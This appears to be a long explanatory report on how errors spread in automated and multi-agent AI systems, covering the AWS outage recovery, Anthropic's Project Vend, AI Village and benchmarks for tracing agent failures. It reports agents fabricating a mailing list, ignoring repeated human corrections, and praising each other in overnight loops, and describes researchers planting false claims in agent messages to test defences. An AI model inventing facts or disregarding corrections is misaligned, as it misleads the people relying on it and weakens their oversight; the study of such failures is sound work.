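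### Overload during the recovery

The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, but DynamoDB itself was working again after less than three. Most of the remaining trouble came from other automated systems as they tried to catch up.

| Problem | What kept it going | What ended it | Pacific time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DynamoDB's addresses were missing | The Enactors could not apply a new plan | Engineers restored the records | 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. |
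| New virtual servers would not start | Attempts to register machines expired and joined the queue again | Engineers limited new work and restarted the managing programs | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. |
| New servers had no network connection | A backlog of delayed network changes | Engineers reduced the load | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. |
| Health checks removed working machines | Results that switched between "failing" and "healthy" overloaded the checking system | Engineers turned off automatic removal | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. |

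The second row describes a closed loop. AWS runs its customers' virtual servers on physical machines, and a managing program must hold a current lease on a machine before it can start new virtual servers there. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB. Leases gradually ran out during the outage, and when DynamoDB returned, the managing programs tried to renew a very large number at once. The renewals took so long that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt led to a new one.

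Waiting would not have helped. Suppose, for illustration, that a managing program can process 100 attempts a minute, an attempt expires after 10 minutes, and 3,000 machines need a lease. In the first 10 minutes, 1,000 machines succeed. The other 2,000 attempts expire, and those machines try again, adding 2,000 new attempts to the back of the queue. If the program works through the expired attempts first, the new ones also expire before it reaches them. No more machines get a lease, and the queue grows by 1,000 every 10 minutes. If engineers instead empty the queue and admit 1,000 attempts at a time, the same program grants leases to the remaining 2,000 machines in 20 minutes.

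AWS's engineers, who had no established procedure for this situation, did something similar after trying several other measures. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected managing programs, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back a little over an hour later.

The health checks set off another chain of reactions. The checking system tests whether machines can handle traffic and withdraws those that fail. It was putting new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. A machine would return when a later check succeeded, then might fail again. This switching added to the checking system's load and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic safeguard that took whole groups of machines out of service. AWS doesn't state whether the delays also caused more false failures, which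 would have made this a self-reinforcing loop as well.

Elsewhere, automatic repairs did harm because another system could not complete them. Redshift, a data analysis service, replaces servers whose access credentials expire. During the disruption it began replacing them when no new servers could start, so the affected groups of servers were stuck partway through the change and customers couldn't use them. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, lost servers because of the health-check failures and could not replace them either.

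A plausible answer can do more damage than an obvious failure. AWS's customer support site, for example, was designed to bypass a system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

People ended all four problems in the table, whereas an automatic pause interrupted the fall in the E-mini market. AWS then switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing problem. It also announced new tests of the recovery process that had collapsed, and a limit on how much capacity failed health checks can remove.

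### A shop run by language-model agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a first-hand account of language-model agents running a small but real business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had set up a shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that builds such experiments. At first, a single agent called Claudius ran the shop at a loss. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius was given better tools and newer models, and two other agents joined it. Seymour Cash was the manager, and Clothius designed and ordered custom products such as T-shirts.

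Claudius talked to customers, looked for suppliers and set prices. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius reported to it through a chat channel. Cash declared that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing could be sold at a margin below 50%. Claudius could not make payments, so a person had to make each purchase.

The manager, Cash, was supposed to stop Claudius from giving too much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic gives only these relative changes, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the shop lost more or less as a result. The shop became more profitable, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened in spite of Cash. Models, tools and instructions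 all changed during the same period, so the effect of the manager alone is uncertain.

In the clearest loop, staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents, Cash and Claudius, had been exchanging messages for hours overnight. In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", with sales growing from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline". Claudius replied with congratulations and a final confirmation. By Cash's count, this had been going on for 12 hours and 47 minutes. Each message prompted another, and the praise grew grander as each agent agreed with the other. Neither agent had a working rule for ending the conversation.

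Anthropic compares these exchanges to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had earlier described in Claude models. An attractor is a state that a system tends to drift towards, so the term describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. Firmer instructions eventually solved most of the problem, but Anthropic doesn't report how long that took or whether the conversations led to any bad business decisions.

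Such a loop is easy to miss. In its *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs said its staff could read almost every customer conversation, but not all of the agents' messages to each other, reasoning and tool use. So it ran other language models alongside the shop agents to look for clear cases of bad behaviour.

### Checks by agents with the same blind spots

Neither Cash nor Claudius saw a problem when an engineer at Anthropic asked to fix a price in advance for onions in January. Cash welcomed the idea and worked out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose and the engineer paying if it fell. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trade in onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan at once.

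Anthropic attributes the shared blind spots to both agents using the same underlying model. This is a reasonable inference, but Anthropic did not test it by trying a manager based on a different model. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that agents built on one model tend to share biases and are less able to correct each other. They also cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

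The employee knew something that neither agent had brought up. Human staff had a similar advantage at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs had a single agent, Mona, run in 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, but dropped the idea when they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because the staff could see the kitchen, they caught the error before anyone tried to cook the eggs, but after Mona had ordered them.

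### A mailing list that never existed

Human corrections had much less effect in AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage in which agents share a group chat. According to Willison, it began with four agents, each with access to a computer. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, tried to organise a public gathering.

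After the operators told the agents to stop looking for a venue and choose a park, o3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco. Sonnet made a form for guests to sign up and began to advertise the event. Then the following happened:

1. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up.
2. It told Sonnet to look up the list.
3. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one, with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.
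4. All four agents began to search for the missing contacts. They continued for four days.

Sonnet's misunderstanding may have made matters worse by leaving an empty file that seemed to support the false claim. An agent that found the file could assume from its name that the list had once existed, and from its emptiness that someone had lost the contents. This is an inference from the order of events, and the agents might have searched just as long without the file.

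The agents kept searching for the list even after several people told them it had never existed. In the onion case, one correction was enough. This may be because Cash only had to drop a plan, while the four agents kept receiving messages from one another about the search. Serval's counter experiment gives this explanation some support, since a single reminder often failed there and a constant one worked. But one incident isn't enough to rule out other explanations, such as differences between the models.

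Agents from two developers joined the search, so the incident is also evidence against relying on a mixture of models to prevent shared errors. In the test runs that Wang and colleagues traced, a typical fabrication led to a visible failure within about five steps. In this incident, the agents kept going for days where people who knew the answer could see them. The operators could identify the message in which the list first appeared but found no apparent reason why o3 had invented it.

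## Why the source of a failure is hard to identify, and how well automated tracing works

In AI Village, agents spent four days searching for a mailing list that didn't exist. An investigator could blame the message that first mentioned the list, the empty file that seemed to confirm it, or the agents' disregard for people's corrections, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

### What "the source" can mean

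Researchers who trace failures may be looking for at least four different things:

- The earliest deviation is the first departure from a correct state whose consequences reach the failure. Wang and colleagues looked for this in their 95 failed runs.
- The decisive error is a step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for this and choose the earliest such step if there are several.
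- The missed check is the moment when a component that should have caught an error let it through. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame this component if the system could still have recovered until then.
- The interaction is a feature of the whole arrangement, such as two agents that correct the same shortage without coordination. It belongs to no single agent or step.

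In the purchasing team, the research agent's false report about the discontinued part is both the earliest deviation and the earliest decisive error. But if the reviewing agent's job included checking the report against the original web page, then under Chen and colleagues' rule the reviewer is the source of the failure. A tracing program that named the research agent would then be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

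*EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out laboratory experiments, uses another rule, which attributes a failure to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. If the purchasing team could have corrected the false claim before it placed an order, the source under this rule might be the order.

### Two agents and one blocked loading bay

The warehouse with two ordering agents shows how much these answers can differ. Each agent corrects 60% of the deviation it sees, but the stock figure is a day old, so a surplus of 100 units leads to growing swings in stock. If the loading bay jams when the surplus passes 150 units, the same equation gives the following results.

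| What changes | Surplus on day 5 | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 191, so the bay jams | The swings keep growing |
| One agent does nothing on the first morning | 122 | The surplus reaches 160 on day 6, and the bay jams |
| One agent leaves for good | None (about 6 units short) | The stock settles |

The earliest deviation is the original surplus of 100, which existed before either agent acted. Perhaps a customer had cancelled an order. Preventing the cancellation would have avoided this jam, but any other disturbance could have started the same swings.

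In a counterfactual test, investigators work out what would have happened if one thing had been different. Removing either agent restores stability, so the test identifies both as sources of the failure. If the investigation ends on day 5, the test also identifies both agents' first actions, because the bay would have stayed clear if either agent had done nothing that morning. A rule that selects the earliest step then identifies only the agent that acted first, perhaps by a second, although both did the same thing for the same reason. If the investigation continues for one more day, neither action is decisive, because the bay jams anyway.

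If a manager had to approve large orders, someone looking for a missed check would blame the manager. Only the interaction between the agents explains why the swings grow. Together, they correct 120% of a deviation that they see a day late. But under this explanation, no single agent or step is the source of the failure.

### Faults that feedback hides

A feedback loop can compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices it. For example, a single agent might restore a warehouse's stock to 1,000 units every evening while a thief takes 10 units a night, later 20 and later 30. The evening stock stays at 1,000. If the supplier can deliver at most 40 extra units a day, the evening stock starts to fall only when the thief takes more than that, and the supplier then seems to be the problem. The theft could have been detected much earlier from the growing orders.

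Feedback in a control loop can hide a fault while compensating for it, which engineers call masking. Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013) warn in *Diagnosis of fault modes masked by control loops* that even severe faults can be masked this way. They developed a method for designing and testing detectors for such faults and applied it to an autonomous hovercraft.

Engineers can disturb the system on purpose to expose faults. *Active Fault Detection*, a research group's web page, describes test signals sent into a system at regular intervals or critical moments to bring out behaviour that normal operation hides. In the warehouse, staff could suspend the orders for one day and count the shelves the next morning. Engineers can also choose a controller that makes faults easier to diagnose. In *Enhancing Fault Isolation Through Nonlinear Controller Design*, Ohran, Mhaskar and colleagues propose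 a feedback law that lets engineers use the system's data to distinguish specific faults, without a record of earlier ones. Such a controller may regulate less well, however.

Language-model agents can hide faults too. An agent that repeats a failing search until it works reports a normal result, so the search tool appears to be working properly until the agent runs out of attempts.

### Cause and effect in a loop

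*Diagnosing Feedback Control Problems*, a guide for technicians, warns that in a feedback loop "everything affects everything else". Seeing two quantities rise together is therefore not enough to tell which started rising first. The North and South warehouses are an example, because each agent also reacts to the other site's surplus. The table shows what happens to a surplus of 100 units when it starts at North and when it starts at South.

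| Day | Starts at North: surplus at North / South | Starts at South: surplus at North / South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 50 / 60 | 60 / 50 |
| 2 | 61 / 60 | 60 / 61 |
| 3 | 66.5 / 66.6 | 66.6 / 66.5 |

By day 3, the two histories differ by a tenth of a unit, so a single miscounted part would hide where the trouble began. A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. The amount the thief stole was uncorrelated with the evening stock because the agent replaced whatever the thief took.

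An experimenter can get around this problem by changing one thing and running the system again, but language models can behave differently on each run by chance. Suppose a team of agents solves a task in three out of ten attempts. After a failed attempt, someone corrects a suspicious first step and the rerun succeeds. This would happen 30% of the time even if the correction made no difference. Running both versions many times would show whether the correction helps, but that is expensive, and a team that sends real orders can't just repeat them.

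Incomplete logs also make failures hard to trace. The technicians' guide recommends checking what goes into and comes out of each component, but the logs in the Who&When benchmark contain only what the agents produced, not the instructions and messages each agent received. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 failures can't be attributed reliably from such logs.

Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems with complete records of inputs, outputs and tool use. With these records, a tracing agent identified the right component in 66% of runs and the exact step in 30%. Removing the inputs lowered these figures to 56% and 19%, and also removing the system description lowered them to 54% and 17%. They also let the tracer rerun the system to check its hypotheses. This raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%,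 or about seven more runs out of 220, so reruns helped much less than complete records did.

### How much of an effect passes through other agents

With a good model of the system, a computer can change one action while keeping the chance events the same, which an ordinary rerun can't do. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use such a model to calculate how an action affected the outcome. They work out which chance events would fit what happened, then replace the action and let the model continue with those same events.

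Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI system recommends a treatment, which a clinician accepts or overrides. In one failed run, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

This change would have affected the patient directly and also changed what the clinician and the AI did later. To separate the two effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a hybrid case, shown in the middle row of this table. The patient receives the original treatment, but the clinician and the AI then act as if the patient had received the other one.

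| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | As they were | 0% |
| Original | As they would have been after the change | 37.4% |
| Changed | As they would have been after the change | 82% |

The agents' later decisions therefore account for 37.4 percentage points, or 45.6% of the effect. The remaining 44.6 points, or 54.4%, come from the change in the patient's condition.

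The order of the calculation matters. If someone instead measures the patient's part first, leaving the later decisions as they were, that part and the agents' part will not always add up to the total, because changing the treatment may help more, or less, when the later decisions suit it.

The method divides the agents' part among individual agents using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It measures how much each agent adds when the agents respond to the change one after another, then averages over all possible orders. In the sepsis example, the AI's later recommendations contributed more than the clinician's later decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen the AI's responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame.

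In the warehouse, the same averaging rule would give each ordering agent half the responsibility for the growing swings, which seems fairer than blaming whoever acted first. It would also split responsibility equally if one agent corrected 90% of the deviation and the other 20%, because each would be stable alone and the swings would occur only with both. This equal split would ignore that one agent reacts more than four times as strongly as the other.

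The simulations also show that a failure rarely has only one possible remedy. Across 600 failed sepsis runs, 8,728 alternative actions, or about 15 per run, would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Some were different treatments at the same step, but a label that records a single decisive error would still leave out many ways to avoid the failure.

The method is hard to apply to teams of language models because it needs a model of how the world responds to each action. It also needs assumptions about chance events that observations alone can't confirm. The tests used few agents and a few dozen steps. In one test, a language model gave instructions to two simulated robots. When a robot picked up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but its score was zero because only the robots could change the world directly. An orchestrator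 that acts only through other agents could also score zero for this reason.

### The Who&When benchmark

When a team of agents that browse the web and write code fails, researchers usually ask another language model to read the log and identify the source of the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, from 126 failed CaptainAgent runs of at most ten steps and 58 failed Magentic-One runs of 5 to 130 steps.

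Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until they agreed. Although the definition refers to what would have happened after a correction, the experts judged this by reading the logs and visiting websites.

The study tested three ways of using a language model as a tracer:

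- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

These are the results for GPT-4o when it also had the correct answer to the original question.

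| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log at once was the best way to find the agent responsible for a failure, while reading step by step was usually better for finding the step. On long runs, though, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to chance: 7.0% is only four correct answers, and guessing would get two or three. On short runs, step-by-step reading found the exact step only 15.3% of the time when it wasn't given the correct answer to the question.

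A developer might be satisfied with an approximate location. Reading the whole run at once gives an answer within five steps of the label in 43.1% of the long runs. This is a loose standard, because that range covers up to 11 of the roughly 33 steps in a typical long run.

The methods were more reliable across many runs than for individual ones. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, which could help a developer decide what to improve first. But 26 of these 58 runs ended in a content-filter crash, which the labels couldn't show because each had to name an agent.

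### AgenTracer: learning from corrected and damaged runs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model specifically to trace failures. They also define the source as the earliest action whose correction turns failure into success, but they actually made the corrections and continued the runs. To label a failed run, they used the following procedure:

1. The language model DeepSeek-R1 receives the run, its error messages and the correct solution.
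2. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction that should not give away the solution.
3. The system continues from the corrected step.
4. If the task now succeeds, this step becomes the label. If not, DeepSeek-R1 tries the next step.

A second procedure planted faults in successful runs. A program changed the action at a random step and let the system continue. If the run then failed, that step was labelled as the source of the failure. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems.

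The first procedure tries each correction only once, so a rerun that succeeds by chance can make it choose the wrong step. If the real error is at step 8 and each earlier rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding for unrelated reasons, the search will stop too early 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷). Even without luck, the chosen step might not contain a mistake. For example, advice at step 2 to check a document's date could prevent an error at step 8, although nothing was wrong with step 2. Planted faults have a known location, but they may be easier to find than natural ones, and a run may fail by chance even when the planted change was harmless.

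The tracer, AgenTracer-8B, is the general model Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning that gave equal rewards for identifying the right agent and the right step. An answer one step away from the right one earned 61% of the step reward, and an answer two steps away earned 14%. The table gives its Who&When results for the setting in which the models had the correct answer to the question.

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
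| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgenTracer-8B | 69.6% | 42.9% | 69.1% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 40.7% | 56.9% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 31.3% | 56.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 58.7% | 4.0% | 42.1% | 1.7% |

The training clearly helped, since the small model found the exact step in 12 long runs, up from one before. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in finding steps is much less certain, because it amounts to two long runs, or one if the models don't have the correct answer. Without the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 was also slightly better on the short runs, with 38.8% against 37.3%.

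AgenTracer-8B had a larger lead on test runs from its own dataset. In mathematics, for example, it found the exact step in 57.6% of runs, compared with 38.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the labels for these test runs came from the same automatic procedures as its training data, so it may partly have learned how the procedures choose a step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave the tracer's explanations to agent systems before they retried a task. Performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2% over three rounds, while feedback from CRITIC, an existing method that used GPT-4.1, sometimes lowered it. These results suggest that the explanations were useful, but not that they named the right step, because general advice in them may also have helped.

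### The best results of 2026

General-purpose models have become much better at tracing failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on the Who&When benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long runs.

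These percentages match 33 out of 63 short runs and 11 out of 28 long ones, so the tests apparently used only about half of the benchmark. With 28 runs, a result of 39.3% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 24% and 58%. The newer Claude Opus 5 found 10 of the 28 steps, which is not meaningfully different from 11.

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether tracing still works on much longer runs. They collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps each, from tasks such as software repair and travel planning. Half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the source of the failure. If an instruction already contains the error and the recipient just carries it out, they count the instruction as the source.

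Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing tracing methods found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of Who&When runs, but in only 2.8% to 13.2% of these longer ones. The two sets also contain different kinds of tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. The researchers' own method, RCTA, first uses summaries to find suspicious steps. It then returns to the original text and compares each step with the instruction before it to decide whether the agent made the error or inherited it. RCTA found the exact step in 24.1% of the longer runs. It named the right role in 51.1%, but always naming the most common role for each type of task would be right in 40.3%.

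| Failed runs | Tracer | Exact step found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, 58 long runs (2025) | GPT-4o, two methods combined | 12.3% |
| Who&When, 58 long runs (2025) | AgenTracer-8B | 20.7% |
| Who&When, apparently 28 long runs (2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, best of five existing methods | 36.4% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs (2026) | Tracing agent with full logs and reruns | 33.3% |
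| LongRCA, 1,140 runs (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA | 24.1% |

These figures can't be ranked together because the runs, the logs and even the definitions of the source differ. Some tracers also had the correct answer to the question. As a rough comparison, AgenTracer-8B's results on the short and long runs combine to between 32% and 36% of all 184 runs, so a general model with an existing method did about as well in 2026 as this specially trained tracer had in 2025.

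Zheng and colleagues also argue that models detect more failures than they report. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the faulty step from a model's internal activity. For seven small models, probes found the exact step in 37% to 48% of short runs, while the best prompt for each model found it in 11% to 24%. But only the probes were trained on labelled runs, so they could have learned where the labels usually fall, as well as what the model had detected.

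### What a high score would prove

A high score shows that a tracer agrees with the labels, but people often disagree about what the labels should be. When two people labelled the same long run for Zhang, Feng and colleagues, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Two experts later reviewed the disagreements and excluded runs that remained unclear, so the final labels should be better than one person's opinion. Still, RCTA's 24.1% is closer to human performance than a comparison with a perfect score suggests.

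Experts may disagree about which step caused a failure because they have different ideas of a good strategy. If an agent writes code to answer a question, an expert who would have searched the web first may call this the mistake, while another accepts it and blames a later step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) measured this disagreement by having three experts mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

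The researchers then asked language models for several answers and compared the models' ranking of likely steps with the experts' ranking. On long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. From this, In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. Their conclusion is partly convincing, because those benchmarks count a reasonable second opinion as wrong. But some of the disagreement among experts may come from differences in how strict they were, and a score of 0.44 still means the model missed many of the experts' priorities.

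Some newer failure labels come mainly from language models. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each pick the step it judged responsible in 1,496 failed runs. A majority vote decided 1,112 labels, and people reviewed the other 384. A tracer that scores well on such data agrees with other language models, which may make the same mistakes.

A tracer can also score well on a benchmark by learning that errors tend to come early. *StepFinder* (2026) is designed to give more weight to early steps, and it reports better results on Who&When than methods that prompt a language model for the answer. This weighting makes sense if future failures resemble those in the benchmark, but it could mislead a developer whose system usually fails late. Comparing each tracer with a rule that uses only a step's position would show how much of the tracer's score position alone could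 explain.

Runs with several independent faults are a problem even when the labels are perfect. Suppose the purchasing team's research agent misreads the web page at step 3, and a budget agent uses last year's prices at step 8. Either mistake alone would ruin the plan. A simple counterfactual test, which corrects one mistake and reruns the task, may find no decisive error because the other mistake can still make the task fail.

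The benchmarks' definitions sound alike, but they handle this case differently. Who&When assumes that every action after the correction is also right, so correcting step 3 removes both mistakes and step 3 is the source. AgenTracer lets the real agents continue after the correction, and the budget agent may well use the old prices again. The search could then end without a label, or with one that depends on chance. *EmbodiedLab* chooses the earlier of two causes if it would have been enough on its own to cause the failure. All three rules leave out the second fault, which the developer also has to repair. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that tracing, which usually identifies one agent and one step, could be extended to identify several causes.

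A more useful test of a tracer is whether its answer leads to a repair that works. *DoVer* (2025) tests each suspected source by changing the run at that point and observing the result. It turned 18% to 28% of Magentic-One's failed attempts into successes, and 49% of another system's failed attempts at a set of mathematics problems. Some of these attempts might have succeeded on a second try, so the results need to be compared with repeated runs without the change.

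*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) makes a related comparison. It breaks one part of a system on purpose, then compares that run with one where the part is intact and one where it works again. Its checks found the fault in every broken run and in none of the 576 others. However, the checks use records that the test software itself writes, and the paper acknowledges that the result confirms only that the experiment works as designed, not that anyone could diagnose a real failure.

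In the warehouse, removing either ordering agent would pass a repair test, and so would keeping both and halving each one's corrections. A tracer that must name one agent and one step could not propose the second repair.

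## How designers limit the growth of errors

A designer can weaken the feedback that enlarges an error, keep a false claim from passing between agents, or repair the damage afterwards. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually a loss of speed, and some interfere with one another.

### Smaller corrections

In the warehouse with two ordering agents and a day-old stock figure, each agent corrects 60% of the deviation it sees, and the swings grow. If each corrected 40% instead, the total correction would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 times the deviation, below the limit of 1. A surplus of 100 would then become 20, −60, −76, −28 and 33 over the next five days, so the stock would still overshoot, but the swings would shrink.

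| Each agent corrects | Total correction | Two agents, day-old figure | One agent, current figure: surplus left after five days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.2 | Swings double about every eight days | 1 |
| 40% | 0.8 | Swings halve about every six days | 8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | Swings halve every two days | 24 |
| 12.5% | 0.25 | Stock settles without swinging | 51 |

As the last column shows, a setting that suits two agents with old information slows down a single agent with fresh information. The right setting also depends on the number of agents, since a third one at 40% would bring the total back to 1.2. Weak reactions also don't suit a line of cars, where they let a slowdown grow.

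A rate limit caps the size of each correction instead of the share of the error it corrects. Suppose both agents keep the 60% rule but may each order or return at most 20 units a day. The surplus falls from 100 to 60, then 20, and after that the stock swings indefinitely between 44 units too many and 44 too few. The loading bay, which jams at a surplus of 150, stays open. But the system is still unstable, because the cap has no effect on corrections under 20 units. The cap also slows the response to a real emergency, since a shortage of 400 units would take at least ten days to fill.

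### One owner, or one slow loop

Designers can avoid the double correction by letting only one agent set each quantity. If the purchasing agent places all the orders and the supplier's agent only sends it forecasts, the total correction is 60% and the stock settles. The conflict manager that Sultana and colleagues tested worked this way.

Giving each setting a single owner doesn't help when two programs change different settings that affect the same thing, as the capacity and admission loops did at one base station. It also removes the kind of backup AWS had in its three Enactors. A system can transfer ownership automatically when the owner fails, but the transfer mechanism can fail too.

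If two loops both have to act, designers can make one much slower than the other. Belter and Głąbowski describe this arrangement in Open RAN, where a slower controller handles policy and long-term optimisation and a faster one runs the xApps. In the warehouse, the first agent might correct 60% of the deviation every day while the second checks only once a fortnight. Even with day-old figures, the first agent alone reduces a surplus of 100 units to less than 3 in 14 days, so the second rarely repeats a correction that the first is already making.

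An error that remains after two weeks usually comes from a lasting change. For example, if customers start taking 30 extra units a day, the shortage settles at 50 units, where the first agent's 60% correction replaces the extra 30. The second agent can remove this shortage with a standing order for 30 units a day, but the warehouse may be short for up to two weeks before it does.

The separation also has to hold when data arrives late. If the stock figure falls three days behind, the daily loop no longer settles, and the second agent intervenes while the swings are growing.

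### Checks where work changes hands

In the purchasing team, where the research agent misread a web page, the designer has to prevent a false claim from becoming the basis of the next agent's work, and making smaller corrections does not help with that.

Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical measures against miscommunication. In one example, an agent that sorts insurance claims passes on a form with fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. An ordinary program can easily check such a form, but it would not catch a plausible false entry.

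A field for the source would help more. Reid and colleagues recommend that shared files record who created them and on what evidence. In AI Village, such a record would have shown that Sonnet had made the mailing-list file itself, without any evidence. In the purchasing team, it would have shown that the plan and its approval both relied on one web page. Someone would still have had to check that page to find that the research agent had misread it.

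Designers can limit the growth of errors by having agents make a fresh observation before they act. A purchasing agent, for example, could open the manufacturer's price list just before it orders a substitute. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* offers some evidence that such feedback matters more than an agent's own reflection. In its software-repair runs, agents overlooked their first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed what they had missed. Agents operating a computer usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. The paper describes this contrast as preliminary because it rests on smaller samples and the two kinds of task differ in other ways too.

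An observation can go out of date before the agent acts on it. If AWS's slow Enactor had checked the plan's age again just before writing, it would probably have avoided the outage. But another Enactor could still have finished an update between the check and the write. To prevent that, the database has to check and write in a single step that no other program can interrupt.

Some measures from earlier sections, such as DAgger and a shorter context, reduce the mistakes a single agent makes, but they can't remove a false file from a shared folder.

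### A layer that tracks claims between agents

Xie and colleagues combined several of these checks in a program that sits between the agents and reads every message. It leaves the team's structure unchanged and works as follows:

1. A language model splits each message into individual claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the program has already confirmed.
3. If a claim follows from the confirmed ones, the program lets it through. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
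4. The treatment of undecided claims depends on the mode. The fast mode passes them on with a warning. The balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as an orchestrator, against outside evidence. The strict mode checks them all.
5. After a set number of failed rewrites, the program deletes contradicted claims. It passes on unresolved ones with a warning but never uses them to confirm anything else.

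To test the program, Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in the messages of teams built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The teams worked on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The researchers stated the claim plainly, presented it as company policy, or presented it as an urgent security fix.

The comparison included self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. It also included AGrail, which checks whole messages, and a guard that checks which agent may act next. The table shows averages over the three teams and three kinds of message.

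| Defence | Final result free of the claim | Usable result free of the claim | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
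| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the guard had respectable results in the first column, but they kept the claim out mostly by preventing the team from finishing its work.

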